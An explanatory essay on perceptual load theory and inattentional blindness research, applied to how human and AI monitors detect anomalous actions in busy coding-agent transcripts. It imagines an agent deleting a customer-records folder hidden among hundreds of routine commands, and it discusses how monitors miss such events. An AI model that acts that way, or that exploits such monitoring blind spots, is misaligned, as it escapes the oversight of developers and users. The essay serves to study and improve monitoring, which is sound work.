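# Perceptual load and the detection of anomalies by human and AI monitors of busy agents

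## Load theory and what it predicts for a monitor

A coding agent is an AI system that programs by running commands, editing files and using the results to decide what to do next. A monitor watches those actions to catch any that are wrong, harmful or unauthorised. The monitor may be the developer who started the agent, or a second AI model that reads the transcript, the written record of the agent's actions and their results.

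Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out old test data. Over half an hour the agent issues 500 commands, most of which list files, run tests or delete temporary folders. All but one are fine. The exception deletes a folder of customer records whose name differs by a few characters from the name of a test folder. The command appears on the screen in plain text, and anyone who read it by itself would see the problem. Will the developer notice it while hundreds of similar lines scroll past? Would a second model reading the same 500 commands do any better?

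The psychologist Nilli Lavie developed perceptual load theory in the mid-1990s to try to settle an argument about distraction. Perceptual load is the demand that a task makes on perception. The theory holds that a task with a high enough load uses up a person's capacity to perceive, so they miss other things in plain view. Lavie did not design the theory for command logs, so applying it to them takes some care.

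### Early and late selection

The argument began in the 1950s, when Colin Cherry played people two streams of speech through headphones, one in each ear, and asked them to follow one. Afterwards they could say very little about the other. Donald Broadbent concluded that people filter what reaches them at an early stage, using crude physical features such as which ear a voice comes from, and work out the meaning only of what gets through. Psychologists call this view early selection.

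Some results did not fit the idea that listeners filter out ignored words before reaching their meaning. Words that an experimenter had earlier paired with electric shocks produced a measurable skin response even when played to the ear that the listener was ignoring. According to the rival view, late selection, people perceive everything and work out what it means, and attention decides only what enters memory or guides behaviour. On this view, Cherry's listeners had understood the second stream and then forgotten it.

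Late selection was hard to refute as long as experimenters questioned people only afterwards. Anne Treisman and Gina Geffen avoided this problem by having listeners tap the table as soon as they heard a target word. The listeners detected 87% of targets in the stream they were following and 8% in the other. Lavie, Beck and Konstantinou (2014), in *Blinded by the load*, count this result in favour of early selection. But in other experiments, people were repeatedly affected by things they were trying to ignore, and the dispute went on for decades.

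In 1994, Lavie and her doctoral supervisor, Yehoshua Tsal, noticed that the two camps had been running different kinds of experiment. Support for early selection came from crowded displays, while support for late selection came from sparse ones, usually with no more than two different items, a target and a distractor. Each camp could therefore be right about its own displays. Tsal, who later became one of the theory's main critics, describes this observation with Benoni in *Conceptual and methodological concerns in the theory of perceptual load* (Benoni and Tsal, 2013).

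Lavie's explanation rests on two assumptions:

- Perception has limited capacity. A person can process only so much at one time.
- Within that capacity, perception is automatic. People cannot decide to perceive less than they are able to, so whatever capacity the task leaves over goes to other things that happen to be present.

People process task-relevant items first. If those items take up all their perceptual capacity, they don't perceive the irrelevant ones, and selection looks early. If some capacity is left over, it goes involuntarily to irrelevant items, and people perceive those too. An easy task therefore leaves people open to distraction however hard they try to concentrate, while a demanding task protects them from it.

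In the laboratory, the ignored item is a distraction, so failing to perceive it counts as success. For a monitor, the same failure could mean missing an anomaly, such as the customer folder in the developer's half hour.

### The letter-search experiments

Lavie's 1995 experiments made these assumptions testable. A row of letters flashes up at the centre of a screen. One of them is the target, an X or a Z, and the participant presses a different key for each as fast as possible. Another letter, the distractor, appears above or below the row, and the participant is told to ignore it. The distractor is sometimes the same letter as the target and sometimes the other target letter, which corresponds to the wrong key. Slower responses in the second case, called distractor interference, show that participants identified the distractor despite their instructions.

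Lavie then varied the number of letters in the row. The target appeared alone under low load and with several neutral letters under high load. The distractor interfered more when the target appeared alone, according to the summary of the experiment in *Perceptual load vs. dilution* (Chen and Cave, 2013).

Benoni and Tsal reprint figures from a similar, later experiment by Johnson and colleagues. When round letter Os surrounded the target, participants took 584 milliseconds on average, and a conflicting distractor slowed them by 65 milliseconds compared with a matching one. When the surrounding letters resembled the target, which made the search harder, the average rose to 775 milliseconds, but a conflicting distractor slowed them by only 11.

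The theory implies a threshold more than a gradual change, since spillover stops only when capacity runs out. Lavie and Cox tested this in *On the Efficiency of Visual Selective Attention* (1997) by adding similar letters to the search a few at a time. Interference disappeared only with more than four relevant items. If something like this holds for a developer, a moderately busy stretch of agent activity might not affect their ability to notice anomalies, while a slightly busier one might reduce it a lot. Nobody can predict where that threshold would be, because four letters on a laboratory screen do not convert into a number of commands per minute. Researchers studying monitors can therefore compare a busier condition with a calmer one, but they cannot conclude that capacity has run out.

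Experimenters can also raise perceptual load by asking for a harder judgment about the same display. For example, they briefly show the same coloured cross in both conditions, and participants report either which arm is green (the easy task) or which arm is slightly longer (the hard task). In an agent's transcript, adding items would mean showing more commands on the screen at once. A harder judgment would mean telling apart long file paths that differ by a few characters, rather than spotting an error message in red.

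A task can become harder without increasing perceptual load. Lavie and Jan de Fockert made the target letter so faint that participants could barely see it. Responses became slower and less accurate, but the distractor interfered at least as much as before. On Lavie's account, a faint letter is harder to see but does not use up more attentional capacity.

### Cognitive load works the other way

Tasks can impose cognitive load as well as perceptual load. Cognitive load is the demand on working memory and control, for instance when a person has to hold a string of digits in mind while doing something else. Lavie, Hirst and colleagues (2004), in *Load Theory of Selective Attention and Cognitive Control*, found that heavy demand doesn't always crowd out perception of everything else.

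Their perceptual-load task closely resembled the 1995 one. *Sugar ingestion and dichotic listening*, a later study that builds on it, describes how participants pressed one key for a z and another for an x, with the target shown either alone or shuffled into a string with S, K, V, J and R. As in the earlier study, a conflicting capital letter nearby slowed them only when the target was alone. In other experiments in the series, Lavie and colleagues instead loaded working memory or made participants coordinate two tasks, and distractor interference increased.

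Load theory proposes two separate mechanisms of selection to explain why high perceptual load reduces distraction while high working memory load increases it. In the passive mechanism, relevant items fill perceptual capacity, so people do not perceive the distractor. The active mechanism applies when people do perceive the distractor and need working memory to keep track of what matters and to stop the distractor from affecting their response. A full working memory weakens this control without changing how visible the distractor is.

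The same reasoning applies to unexpected events. In an experiment by de Fockert and Bremner, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the last trial a small square appeared without warning. More of them noticed the square when they were also under a heavy memory load. *Weight and See* reports this result alongside its own experiment, in which a memory load improved people's identification of irrelevant faces but made no difference for buildings. Fougnie and Marois, by contrast, found that people missed an unexpected object more often when they had to rearrange verbal material in their heads than when they only had to rehearse it. These results may conflict because rearranging material and holding it are different demands, though "cognitive load" covers both.

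We call a developer "busy" both when they are trying to remember the agent's plan and two unanswered messages and when they are comparing near-identical paths line by line. On Lavie's account, only the developer comparing paths is in danger of not seeing the wrong command. The one trying to remember the plan and messages may well see it but fail to respond sensibly, having lost track of what the agent was supposed to be doing.

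All of this is disputed. Benoni and Tsal argue that nobody has defined perceptual load precisely enough to test. Benoni (2025), in *Does the absence of the load effect*, still defends a rival explanation of the letter-search results. Snowden and Gray (2025), in *Reduction in Distraction Due to Perceptual Load*, ran six experiments in which load did not affect distraction. The theory is useful here mainly because it makes definite predictions, including some that are not common sense.

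### Not seeing and not reporting

Distractor interference is an indirect measure, based on how much an ignored letter slows a person's response. A monitor's failure is more like inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected event while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, from 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a video of a ball game, and about half did not report a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the scene. Load theory implies that such failures should become more common as the counting task demands more of perception, and Lavie and colleagues review several experiments in which they did.

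But a person who did not report an event may have seen nothing, or may have seen something faintly and not trusted it enough to mention it. Lavie and colleagues raise this concern about their own evidence, because high load may make people more reluctant to report an event they noticed only faintly.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, measures separately how well a monitor can tell anomalies from harmless commands and how much evidence it demands before reporting a command. The theory assumes that every command gives the monitor some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Anomalies give more on average than harmless commands, but both vary, so the two ranges overlap. The monitor reports a command when the evidence passes a cut-off, called the criterion. The monitor's ability to tell the two kinds of command apart is its sensitivity, measured by the distance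 between their average amounts of evidence and written d′ (pronounced "d-prime").

Two rates are enough to calculate it. The hit rate H is the share of anomalies that the monitor reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless commands that it reports by mistake. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The formula assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of command. Here are three invented watches:

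| Watch | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Cut-off, measured from the average harmless command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 1.28 |
| Busy, first version | 50% | 10% | 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Busy, second version | 50% | 2% | 0 + 2.05 = 2.05 | 2.05 |

In both busy watches the monitor catches half of the anomalies, down from 80%, so the hit rate alone doesn't distinguish them. In the first version, the false alarm rate is unchanged and d′ has dropped from about 2.1 to about 1.3, which means the monitor has become worse at telling the wrong command from the right ones. In the second version, d′ is about 2.05, almost what it was in the calm watch. The monitor can still tell them apart and has mostly become stricter about raising an alarm.

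The strictness may be reasonable, since over 500 commands a false-alarm rate of 10% means about 50 needless interruptions and a rate of 2% means about ten. Strictness and lost sensitivity need different remedies. A monitor with a strict criterion can catch more if told to flag anything doubtful, though it will also raise more false alarms. A monitor that has lost sensitivity will also catch some more with the same instruction, but it will raise more false alarms for each extra hit than it did in the calm watch. Restoring the earlier trade-off requires reducing the load or sharing it among more monitors.

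(Many papers place the zero point of the criterion halfway between the two averages instead. On that scale the three watches come out at 0.22, 0.64 and 1.03, so the monitor in the first busy watch also looks stricter, although its false alarms have not changed. A reported shift in criterion therefore does not rule out a loss of sensitivity.)

Much of the evidence about monitors cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure, because it records how often people or AI monitors noticed an event but not how often they raised false alarms. The classic inattentional blindness experiment has this problem, since each participant is shown a single unexpected event. Any test of an AI monitor has the same problem if it reports how many planted anomalies the monitor caught but not how many harmless actions it flagged.

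### What is the monitor's task?

A more basic difficulty with applying load theory to monitors is that the theory concerns things outside the task. *Establishing gaze markers of perceptual load during multi-target visual search* states that the greater the load of the central task, the fewer resources remain for anything else. The distractor letter and the gorilla are both outside the task. But finding anomalies may be a monitor's whole job, in which case the wrong command is the target.

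Whether the theory applies depends on how somebody has set up the watching. Three arrangements are common enough to need separate treatment.

A monitor may check the transcript against a list of violations, such as deleting anything outside the test folder, sending data to an outside address or switching off a test. Every anomaly that matters is then a target of the search. A long or confusing transcript may still make the search slower and less accurate, but nearly all theories of visual search predict that. If such a monitor gets worse as the transcript grows, the result gives little support to Lavie's account.

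A monitor may be given one specific question but also be expected to report anything else serious. For example, it might be asked whether the agent's code does what the customer asked for. Whoever set it up assumes that it would also mention a deleted customer folder if it came across one, though nobody has listed that event. This is close to the gorilla experiment, because the question takes up capacity and leaves only the remainder for noticing the deletion. A lot of review also works this way in practice, since the person who writes the question cannot foresee everything that could go wrong.

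When the developer writes a report in one window while the agent runs in another, the entire transcript lies outside the task, as the distractor letter lay outside the row. What the developer notices then depends on the perceptual load of the report more than on the pace of the agent. Load theory predicts that if the report is perceptually easy, the agent's activity should keep distracting the developer, which will be annoying but will make the wrong command easier to catch.

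The arrangement can change during a session. A developer may begin by checking every command against a mental list and, twenty minutes later, be answering email with the agent in the corner of the screen. The same wrong command in the transcript would be part of the developer's task at the start but outside it later.

### Three predictions

From this the theory yields three predictions that studies of monitors can bear out or contradict.

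1. Higher perceptual load lowers the monitor's sensitivity, and not only its willingness to report.
2. Cognitive load does not have this effect.
3. The loss under perceptual load falls on events outside the assigned task more than on the targets that the task names.

Load theory predicts lower sensitivity (d′) under high load because perceptual capacity runs out. A person who has not perceived an event has no evidence about it, and relaxing the criterion does not supply any. To test this prediction, a study must measure false alarms as well as hits, and compare two levels of load that differ in the number of items or the fineness of the judgment. Lavie and colleagues report laboratory experiments that met these conditions and found lower d′ under high load, even for a faint shape at the edge of the screen that participants knew to expect. If hits and false alarms fell together while d′ stayed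 the same, that would count against the theory.

The prediction about cognitive load distinguishes Lavie's account from the plain idea that busy people miss things. If having to remember digits increases a monitor's misses as much as having to read more commands does, a general shortage of effort or time explains the pattern and perceptual capacity has no special role. However, the prediction covers only whether the monitor perceives the event. A monitor with a full working memory may read a violation correctly but still miss it because it has lost track of its list or forgotten which folders the agent had permission to touch. Cognitive load could cause misses in this way without contradicting the theory, especially under the list arrangement.

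High load should impair detection of events outside the task most, because named targets draw on capacity first and everything else gets what is left. But at any level of load, people more readily notice what they are looking for. Psychologists call what an observer has been told or has learned to look for the attentional set, and a gap between detection of listed and unlisted anomalies shows only that the set matters. Load theory predicts that this gap widens as load rises. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of listed violations and 60% of unlisted ones in a short, simple transcript. If a crowded transcript brings these down to 80% and 50%, load has reduced both equally and the prediction fails. If it brings them down to 85% and 30%, the prediction holds, at least as far as hit rates can show. The cleanest test would plant the same wrong command in the same transcript and name it as a target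 for only one group of monitors, because otherwise the unlisted anomalies may just be harder to recognise.

Lavie's theory is about human perception, and none of its evidence comes from machines. A language model receives the transcript as text, together with its instructions, rather than watching lines scroll past, and it may have no spare capacity of the kind the theory describes. The predictions can still be used to describe the behaviour of AI monitors. More actions in a transcript, or actions that are harder to tell apart, can represent perceptual load, and an unrelated item to keep track of can represent cognitive load. A model that showed all three effects would fail in the same pattern as a person, possibly for quite different reasons.

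## Load-induced blindness in the laboratory

A slow key press is weak evidence of what a person saw. In the letter-search experiments, the conflicting letter might have slowed people down without their being aware of it, or they might have seen it clearly every time and given it less weight when the search got hard. To find out whether high load makes people miss things, experimenters have to ask them what they saw. Lavie's laboratory at first asked each participant about a single unexpected item, and later asked on trial after trial about something the participant knew might appear.

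### A surprise on the last trial

*The role of perceptual load in inattentional blindness* (Cartwright-Finch and Lavie, 2007) reported that people noticed an unexpected object less often when their main task had a higher perceptual load. Cartwright-Finch's doctoral thesis, *Inattentional blindness* (2005), describes the displays and gives the counts.

Visitors to the Science Museum in London looked at a cross that flashed up for 110 milliseconds before a patterned mask replaced it. One arm was blue and the other green, and one was slightly longer. Half of the visitors had the easy task of saying which arm was blue, and the other half had to say which was longer. On the sixth trial, a small black outline of a square appeared near the cross. As soon as the visitor had answered the usual question, the experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything new. Eleven of the 20 people judging colour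 had noticed the square, but only two of the 20 judging length had.

Both groups saw the same displays, so clutter on the screen cannot explain the difference. The experimenter then showed the sixth display again, told people to look for anything extra, and excluded from the analysis anyone who still missed the square, so poor eyesight cannot explain the difference either.

A second experiment raised the load by adding items. People searched for an X or an N in a ring of six positions shown for 200 milliseconds. Dots filled the other five positions under low load, and letters filled them under high load. The square appeared well outside the ring so the letters would not crowd it. Cartwright-Finch repeated both experiments and then changed each one to address objections.

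| Main task | Noticed the square, low load | Noticed the square, high load |
|---|---|---|
| Cross: colour or length | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Letter search: one letter or six | 16 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Cross, repeated | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Letter search, repeated | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Cross: obvious or subtle length difference, trials mixed | 13 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Letter search, trials mixed and answers delayed | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

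With the groups combined, 78% of people noticed the square under low load and 34% under high load. The groups are small, but the difference is in the same direction every time.

Cartwright-Finch mixed easy and hard trials because people who know a hard trial is coming might narrow their focus. The more than 100 trials came in random order, so participants couldn't tell which kind would come next, and the difference between easy and hard trials remained.

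The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe suggested that people in these experiments see the object but forget it before anyone asks, which he called inattentional amnesia. Hard searches take longer, which leaves more time to forget, so Cartwright-Finch made everyone wait a second before answering. Response times were then almost identical (335 milliseconds under low load, 334 under high), but people under high load still missed the square more often.

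In her thesis, she concludes that this discredits the amnesia account. It does rule out a longer wait as the cause, but people under high load might also form a weaker memory that fades faster over the same wait. Lavie and colleagues later accepted that forgetting could explain part of the result. *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness* (Rensink, 2025) still lists blindness or amnesia among the unsettled questions. The answer matters less for someone watching an agent than for a theory of perception, because a developer who sees a wrong command and completely forgets it within a second will not stop the agent.

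In other experiments in the thesis, the unexpected object appeared exactly where people were looking. They were no more likely to notice it there than off to the side, and high load still made them miss it. A monitor under high load may therefore miss an anomaly even when looking at the right part of a log. People noticed upright faces whatever the load, so some things seem to be immune to its effect, but a wrong file path is unlikely to be one of them.

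Increasing load does not always increase blindness. Remington, Cartwright-Finch and Lavie (2014), in *I can see clearly now*, gave the cross task to adults and to children from the age of seven. The longer arm stayed the same length, and the shorter arm was either about a fifth or about half as long. This moderate increase in difficulty made children miss the square more often but had no such effect on adults. That fits the claim that spillover stops only when capacity runs out, if children have less capacity. A study that finds no effect of load on adults may therefore not have loaded them enough, so the theory is hard to refute with a single negative result.

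The effect also appears in displays that last longer than a flash. In an experiment that Lavie and colleagues describe, people tracked moving letters while an unexpected cross moved over the screen. When the letters moved slowly, 71% of participants noticed the cross, compared with 32% when the letters moved fast.

*A tale of two theories* (2022) combined 317 results from 81 studies that had varied either load or attentional set. Attentional set had the larger effect overall, so although load makes a difference, what people are looking for seems to matter more.

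### A shape that people were told to expect

When each participant sees only one unexpected event, researchers cannot tell whether a failure to report it reflects reduced sensitivity or reluctance to report. Macdonald and Lavie (2008) therefore tested whether load reduces sensitivity by using an event that participants expected.

Participants searched for a letter as before, under low or high load. They also knew that a meaningless squiggle might appear at the edge of the display, and on each trial they reported whether it had. Some trials had no squiggle, so Macdonald and Lavie could count false alarms as well as hits. Sensitivity (d′) was lower under high load. Macdonald and Lavie called this load-induced blindness, although "blindness" is a strong word for a drop in sensitivity, since people can still detect the shape most of the time.

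The design rules out several other explanations. Participants were waiting for the squiggle, so they did not miss it because it was unexpected. Lavie and colleagues point out in their review that the criterion did not shift along with d′, so the misses were not due to people becoming more reluctant to say "present". In some of the experiments, participants reported the squiggle before they answered the letter search, which left little time for forgetting and made it less likely that people under high load were neglecting the squiggle task.

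Macdonald and Lavie found that perceptual load lowered sensitivity to the squiggle (d′), but working memory load did not change it. These results are the clearest support for the first two predictions.

The second prediction has less support outside the letter search. In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2016), 20 people did a simulated air traffic control task while reporting odd tones. Higher cognitive load meant guiding two aircraft instead of one, and higher perceptual load meant responding to notifications about 21 other aircraft instead of seven. People missed more tones when guiding two aircraft, but the number of other aircraft made no difference. This is the reverse of what load theory predicts, though guiding a second aircraft also gives a person more to look at.

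The squiggle experiments are also a problem for the third prediction, that load mainly affects events outside the assigned task. Participants had been told to report the squiggle, yet load still reduced their sensitivity to it. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the effects of load do not depend on whether an event is relevant or expected, and they cite a study in which load reduced interference from relevant and irrelevant distractors equally. An event's priority may be what protects it. These participants put the letter search first, and the squiggle received only the attention left over. If so, a developer who is checking code for correctness and has also been told to watch for deletions could still miss them in a busy stretch.

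All this makes the 2008 design much closer to monitoring than a surprise trial is. Most people who supervise an agent know that an anomaly may appear. They have a way to report it, and they have to make the same decision repeatedly.

The comparison is limited because the displays in these experiments last a fraction of a second. A command usually stays on the screen for longer, and the developer can scroll back to it, so a lapse that would be final in the laboratory may do no harm. A squiggle needs only to be detected, but a wrong file path looks like any other until someone reads it and compares it with what the agent had permission to touch, so a monitor can see the line and still miss the anomaly. Experimenters also tell participants to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, whereas a developer's eyes move around. Many of the commands that a developer misses may be ones they never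 looked at, which is a simpler failure than the one load theory describes.

### Sounds missed during a visual task

If a busy screen makes people miss things on it, the agent could sound an alert, but this works only if hearing has perceptual capacity separate from vision.

Macdonald and Lavie (2011) had people judge either the colour (low load) or the length (high load) of a cross's arms, and played a brief tone with the cross on the last trial. According to *The unnoticed zoo*, a later study of animal sounds hidden in music, 21 of 28 people reported the tone under low load and only seven did under high load. In another version, everyone judged length, and the difference between the arms was either obvious or subtle. People were still less likely to hear the tone when the difference was subtle, but Scientific American's *Hey, Did You Hear?* notes that the result was weaker.

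Researchers next told people about the tone, as they had with the square. Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, ran four experiments in which participants listened for a tone while searching a display. High visual load made them less sensitive to the tone, even when it came on half of the trials and even when they reported it before answering the search. Murphy and Dalton (2016), in *Out of Touch?*, found a similar loss in a different laboratory for a vibration that came on half of the trials. Both results suggest that the senses share capacity.

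*The unnoticed zoo* reports that Murphy and other colleagues ran four experiments that combined a listening task with an extra sound, and found no effect of load in any of them. Nobody has a settled explanation for why a hard visual task should interfere with hearing when a hard listening task does not.

The effect on detecting tones was small in *Inattentional Deafness* (2015), a study that recorded the brain's responses to sounds and led to headlines about people going deaf while they look at screens. In *Visual effort and inattentional deafness* (2015), Daniel Simons, one of the psychologists behind the gorilla experiment, points out that people judged correctly whether there had been a tone on 92% of trials with the easy visual task and 88% with the hard one. Only 11 people took part, and a difference in response bias could account for much of the gap. Simons also objects to the name,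 because inattentional deafness means missing a sound that one had no reason to expect, and these people were listening for the tone.

Listeners were still correct on 88% of trials, which is far from deafness, but their errors rose by half, from 8% to 12%. An increase of this size would matter for a monitor judging thousands of events, but hardly at all for a developer listening for one alert in an afternoon. The surprise experiments suggest a much larger risk when nobody has mentioned the sound in advance.

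### The response of the visual cortex

Brain recordings are useful because they do not depend on what people are willing to report. Lavie and colleagues review studies in which the visual cortex responded less to ignored letters, pictures of places, flickering checkerboards and moving dots when the main task had a high load. The reduction reaches the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first arrive in the cortex, and the relay station before it. Electrical recordings show a difference within the first tenth of a second. Forgetting and reluctance to speak up are unlikely to explain such an early effect.

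A weaker response in the visual cortex does not always mean that a person sees less. Bahrami and colleagues showed people striped patterns in one eye and made them invisible by showing a flickering image to the other. High load also weakened the primary visual cortex's response to these patterns, although people could not see them under either high or low load. At the time of the 2014 review, only one imaging study of load had also measured awareness. It used an illusion in which a still image seems to drift after a person has watched movement for a while. The illusion was shorter when people had done a harder task during the movement.

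Muggleton and colleagues linked brain activity more directly to what people see. A magnetic pulse over the part of the cortex that handles motion can make a person see a flash of light that is not there. During a hard letter search, people needed a stronger pulse to see the flash, even when they reported the flash before giving their search answer.

Lavie and colleagues then tested whether load has the same effect as lowering an image's contrast. Fourteen students had to remember one or six coloured squares shown in the middle of the screen, while a striped patch appeared at the same moment to one side. They first reported which way the patch tilted, then answered a question about the squares. To judge the tilt equally well, they needed a contrast of 18% with one square and 27% with six. At the highest contrasts, the number of squares did not affect how well they judged the tilt.

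The authors suggest that this reduction in effective contrast could account for load-induced blindness in general. That seems doubtful for the surprise experiments, where people missed a black outline on a white background. If the explanation were right, load should not make developers miss text on a screen, which normally has high contrast. The task is also hard to classify. Remembering the colours and positions of six squares looks like a load on working memory, which is supposed to leave perception unaffected. Lavie and colleagues class it as perceptual load because people had to take in all six squares at the moment the patch appeared. The distinction is reasonable, but it shows how easily researchers can assign a task to either category once they know the result.

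Artificial networks can lose sensitivity in a similar way. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes a network, modelled on the brain, that had to detect whether one of up to eight striped patches had changed its tilt. Each added patch made a change harder for the network to detect. However, any of the patches could have changed, so each added patch was another place where noise could be mistaken for a change. Almost any detector would be expected to do worse with more places to check, so the drop is only weak evidence of a shortage of capacity.

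### What people pick up without noticing

Someone who says they noticed nothing may still have taken something in. *The attentional cost of inattentional blindness* (2008) reports three experiments in which 97 of 165 people failed to notice an unexpected object moving across the display. The object made people less accurate at their main task only if they had not noticed it. Pugnaghi, Memmert and Kreitz (2020), in *Loads of unconscious processing*, cite evidence that an unnoticed object can also slow people down when it conflicts with what they are judging.

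These signs are indirect, much like distractor interference. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, questioned people directly. Participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to the side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The experimenters then made these people choose between possible answers about the line. Across the study, people who had reported nothing did better than chance on questions about features such as the object's location or colour.

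In her thesis, Cartwright-Finch asked people to pick the unexpected shape out of four, and those who said they had not noticed it did no better than guessing. But she had only 24 such people in one group and nine in the other, too few to reveal a slight advantage. Even when a group scores above chance, a few people may have seen the object quite well and said no because they were unsure that it counted as unusual, rather than everyone having seen a little.

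There is good reason to think that some people who say they noticed nothing did see the unexpected object. Nartker and colleagues also questioned people who had been shown no such object. A yes from this group was a false alarm, so the experimenters could estimate sensitivity and criterion across whole groups, even though each person answered only once. Participants were biased towards saying that they had noticed nothing. On one reviewer's modest reading, the paper shows that poor ways of collecting reports after the event exaggerate how much people miss. *Sensitivity to highly salient features in dynamic inattentional blindness*, a conference abstract by Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2024), extends the question to moving displays, which are closer to a scrolling log.

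So some of the misses in Cartwright-Finch's table probably come from reluctance to report the square. This may not explain any of the difference between low and high load, since people may be equally reluctant under both. Adding people who are shown no square to each group would help to test this. If those doing the harder task also gave fewer false alarms, part of the apparent blindness would be caution. A developer who says that nothing looked odd may be cautious in the same way, so asking "Which folders did it delete?" might reveal more than asking "Did you notice anything unusual?"

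## Experiments that challenge the load explanation

Most of the letter-search experiments raised perceptual load by adding letters. Extra letters make the search harder, but they also give the distractor more neighbours, and either change might stop the distractor from interfering. In 2010, Yehoshua Tsal, who had helped to start load theory, and Hanna Benoni argued that the neighbours alone stop the interference, an effect they called dilution.

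### Many letters and an easy search

The idea of dilution came from the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name a colour when they can also see the word for a different one. In 1983, Kahneman and Chajczyk asked people to name the colour of a bar with a conflicting colour word nearby. Adding a second word, unrelated to colour, cut the slowing by about half. People did not have to do anything with the added word, so it did not make their task harder. *Dilution, Not Load, Affects Distractor Processing* (Wilson, Muroi and MacLeod, 2011) describes several possible mechanisms. People may read only one of the two words each time, and half the time it is the harmless one. They may read both, but less thoroughly. Or the words may interfere with each other early, when the brain has registered only their strokes and shapes.

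To separate the number of letters from the difficulty of the search, Tsal and Benoni added a display that has many letters but needs no search. *Modeling the Effects of Perceptual Load* describes one version. Participants identified a target letter at a corner of an invisible square, with a larger white distractor beside the square. Under low load, the target appeared alone. Under high load, letters in the target's colour filled the other three corners, so participants had to search. In the added display, those three letters were green and the target was red, or vice versa, so the target stood out. Participants responded to this display as quickly as to the target alone, which confirms that it was easy.

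Benoni recounts that interference in the easy crowded displays either disappeared or fell sharply. On a simple reading of load theory, the distractor should still have interfered, because an easy task leaves spare capacity no matter how many letters are on the screen. In several comparisons, the distractor interfered more when the crowded display was hard to search than when it was easy, the reverse of what load theory predicts.

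Benoni and Tsal see the same pattern in the study by Johnson and colleagues. When participants searched among letters resembling the target, a conflicting distractor slowed them by 11 milliseconds. When a cue showed them where the target would be, they responded 275 milliseconds faster to the same letters, but the distractor still slowed them by 11 milliseconds. The search had become easy, but interference had not returned. However, when the surrounding letters were all Os, the distractor interfered without the cue but not with it, so knowing where to look may have been enough by itself to prevent interference.

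Wilson and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which 32 students looked for an X or an N in a ring of six positions. Before the letters appeared, white plus signs marked the two or six positions where the target could be. Two or six letters then flashed for a tenth of a second, with a distractor in the middle of the ring. This design let the experimenters add four letters either in positions the students had to search or in positions they could rule out.

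| Positions where the target could be | Letters shown | Response time with a neutral distractor | Extra time with a conflicting distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 603 ms | 39 ms |
| 2 | 6 | 634 ms | 19 ms |
| 6 | 2 | 617 ms | 50 ms |
| 6 | 6 | 737 ms | 31 ms |

Four extra letters slowed the students by an average of 21 milliseconds when they could rule out those letters' positions and by 111 when they could not. If load were responsible, the letters should have reduced interference far more when students had to search them, but the two reductions were nearly equal, at 20 and 19 milliseconds. Interference increased slightly when students had more positions to consider but the same number of letters, although the statistical evidence for this increase was marginal.

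Two follow-ups, in which the distractor had its own colour, gave less clear results. Letters that students had to search reduced interference by 33 and 29 milliseconds, compared with 14 and 11 for letters they could rule out. Load theory predicts a difference in this direction, but it was not significant. Wilson and colleagues suggest that there was too little interference to begin with for the irrelevant letters to remove much. Among the half of the students who showed the most interference, the two reductions were almost equal, at 22 and 21 milliseconds. This explanation is reasonable, but they tested it only after seeing the results. The experiments are convincing evidence that irrelevant letters reduce interference, but weaker evidence that a harder search does nothing to reduce it.

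If dilution is the whole explanation, the other items on a crowded screen weaken the effect of an odd item without using up anyone's capacity, whether or not the person needs to read them. Suppose a coding agent's commands appear in white, with routine test output in grey between them, so that a developer checking the commands can easily skip the output. On a simple load account, the grey lines do no harm, but on a dilution account they still weaken the effect of an unexpected warning among them, so hiding them would help more than dimming them. Applying dilution to warnings in this way goes well beyond the evidence, because dilution experiments measure how much a letter slows a key press, not whether anyone notices the letter.

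### Lavie's reply

Lavie and Torralbo (2010) answered that load theory can explain the easy crowded display. People looking at it have capacity to spare, but the distractor has to compete for that capacity with three letters in the wrong colour. People perceive those letters too, but their response times don't show it because the letters do not correspond to either key. To test this, Lavie and Torralbo replaced the neutral letters with conflicting ones. Interference returned, so people were processing letters they did not need to look at.

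The exchange settled less than either side claimed. After the reply, the absence of interference no longer shows that spare capacity did not spill over. Both sides now accept that extra items take something away from the distractor even when the task is easy, but they disagree about whether to call it capacity. The reply also doesn't explain why the distractor sometimes interferes more during a hard search, which should use up the capacity that an easy one leaves over. Benoni suggests that searching may add to the demands on working memory or weaken control, which in Lavie's own theory increases distraction. A letter search could then raise perceptual and cognitive load together, with opposite effects on interference.

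Later experiments have supported both sides. Mevorach, Tsal and Humphreys (2014), in *Low level perceptual, not attentional, processes modulate distractor interference*, tested patients with neglect, who tend to ignore one side of space because of brain damage. Letters on the ignored side still removed interference from a distractor, even though the patients should have given those letters little attention. Chen and Cave also found results that fit dilution better than load, but concluded that the number of extra items is too simple a measure, because what people are looking for affects how far they process each item. Scalf, Torralbo and colleagues (2013), in *Competition explains limited attention and perceptual resources*, combine the two accounts by proposing that items compete for representation in the visual cortex, which produces dilution, and that a demanding task favours the items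 it needs in that competition.

Dilution cannot explain results from experiments that change the task without changing the display. Folk (2013), in *Dissociating compatibility effects and distractor costs in the additional singleton paradigm*, made the perceptual judgment more complex, and the distractor's identity stopped affecting responses. In Cartwright-Finch's cross experiments, people judging length missed the square far more often than people judging colour in the same display. Raveh and Lavie found that a hard visual search made people less sensitive to tones, and it is hard to see how letters could dilute a tone. Macdonald and Lavie's squiggle experiments are more vulnerable to the dilution explanation because they used a letter search, and the high-load letters might have lowered d′ by competing with the squiggle.

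### Deciding what counts as high load

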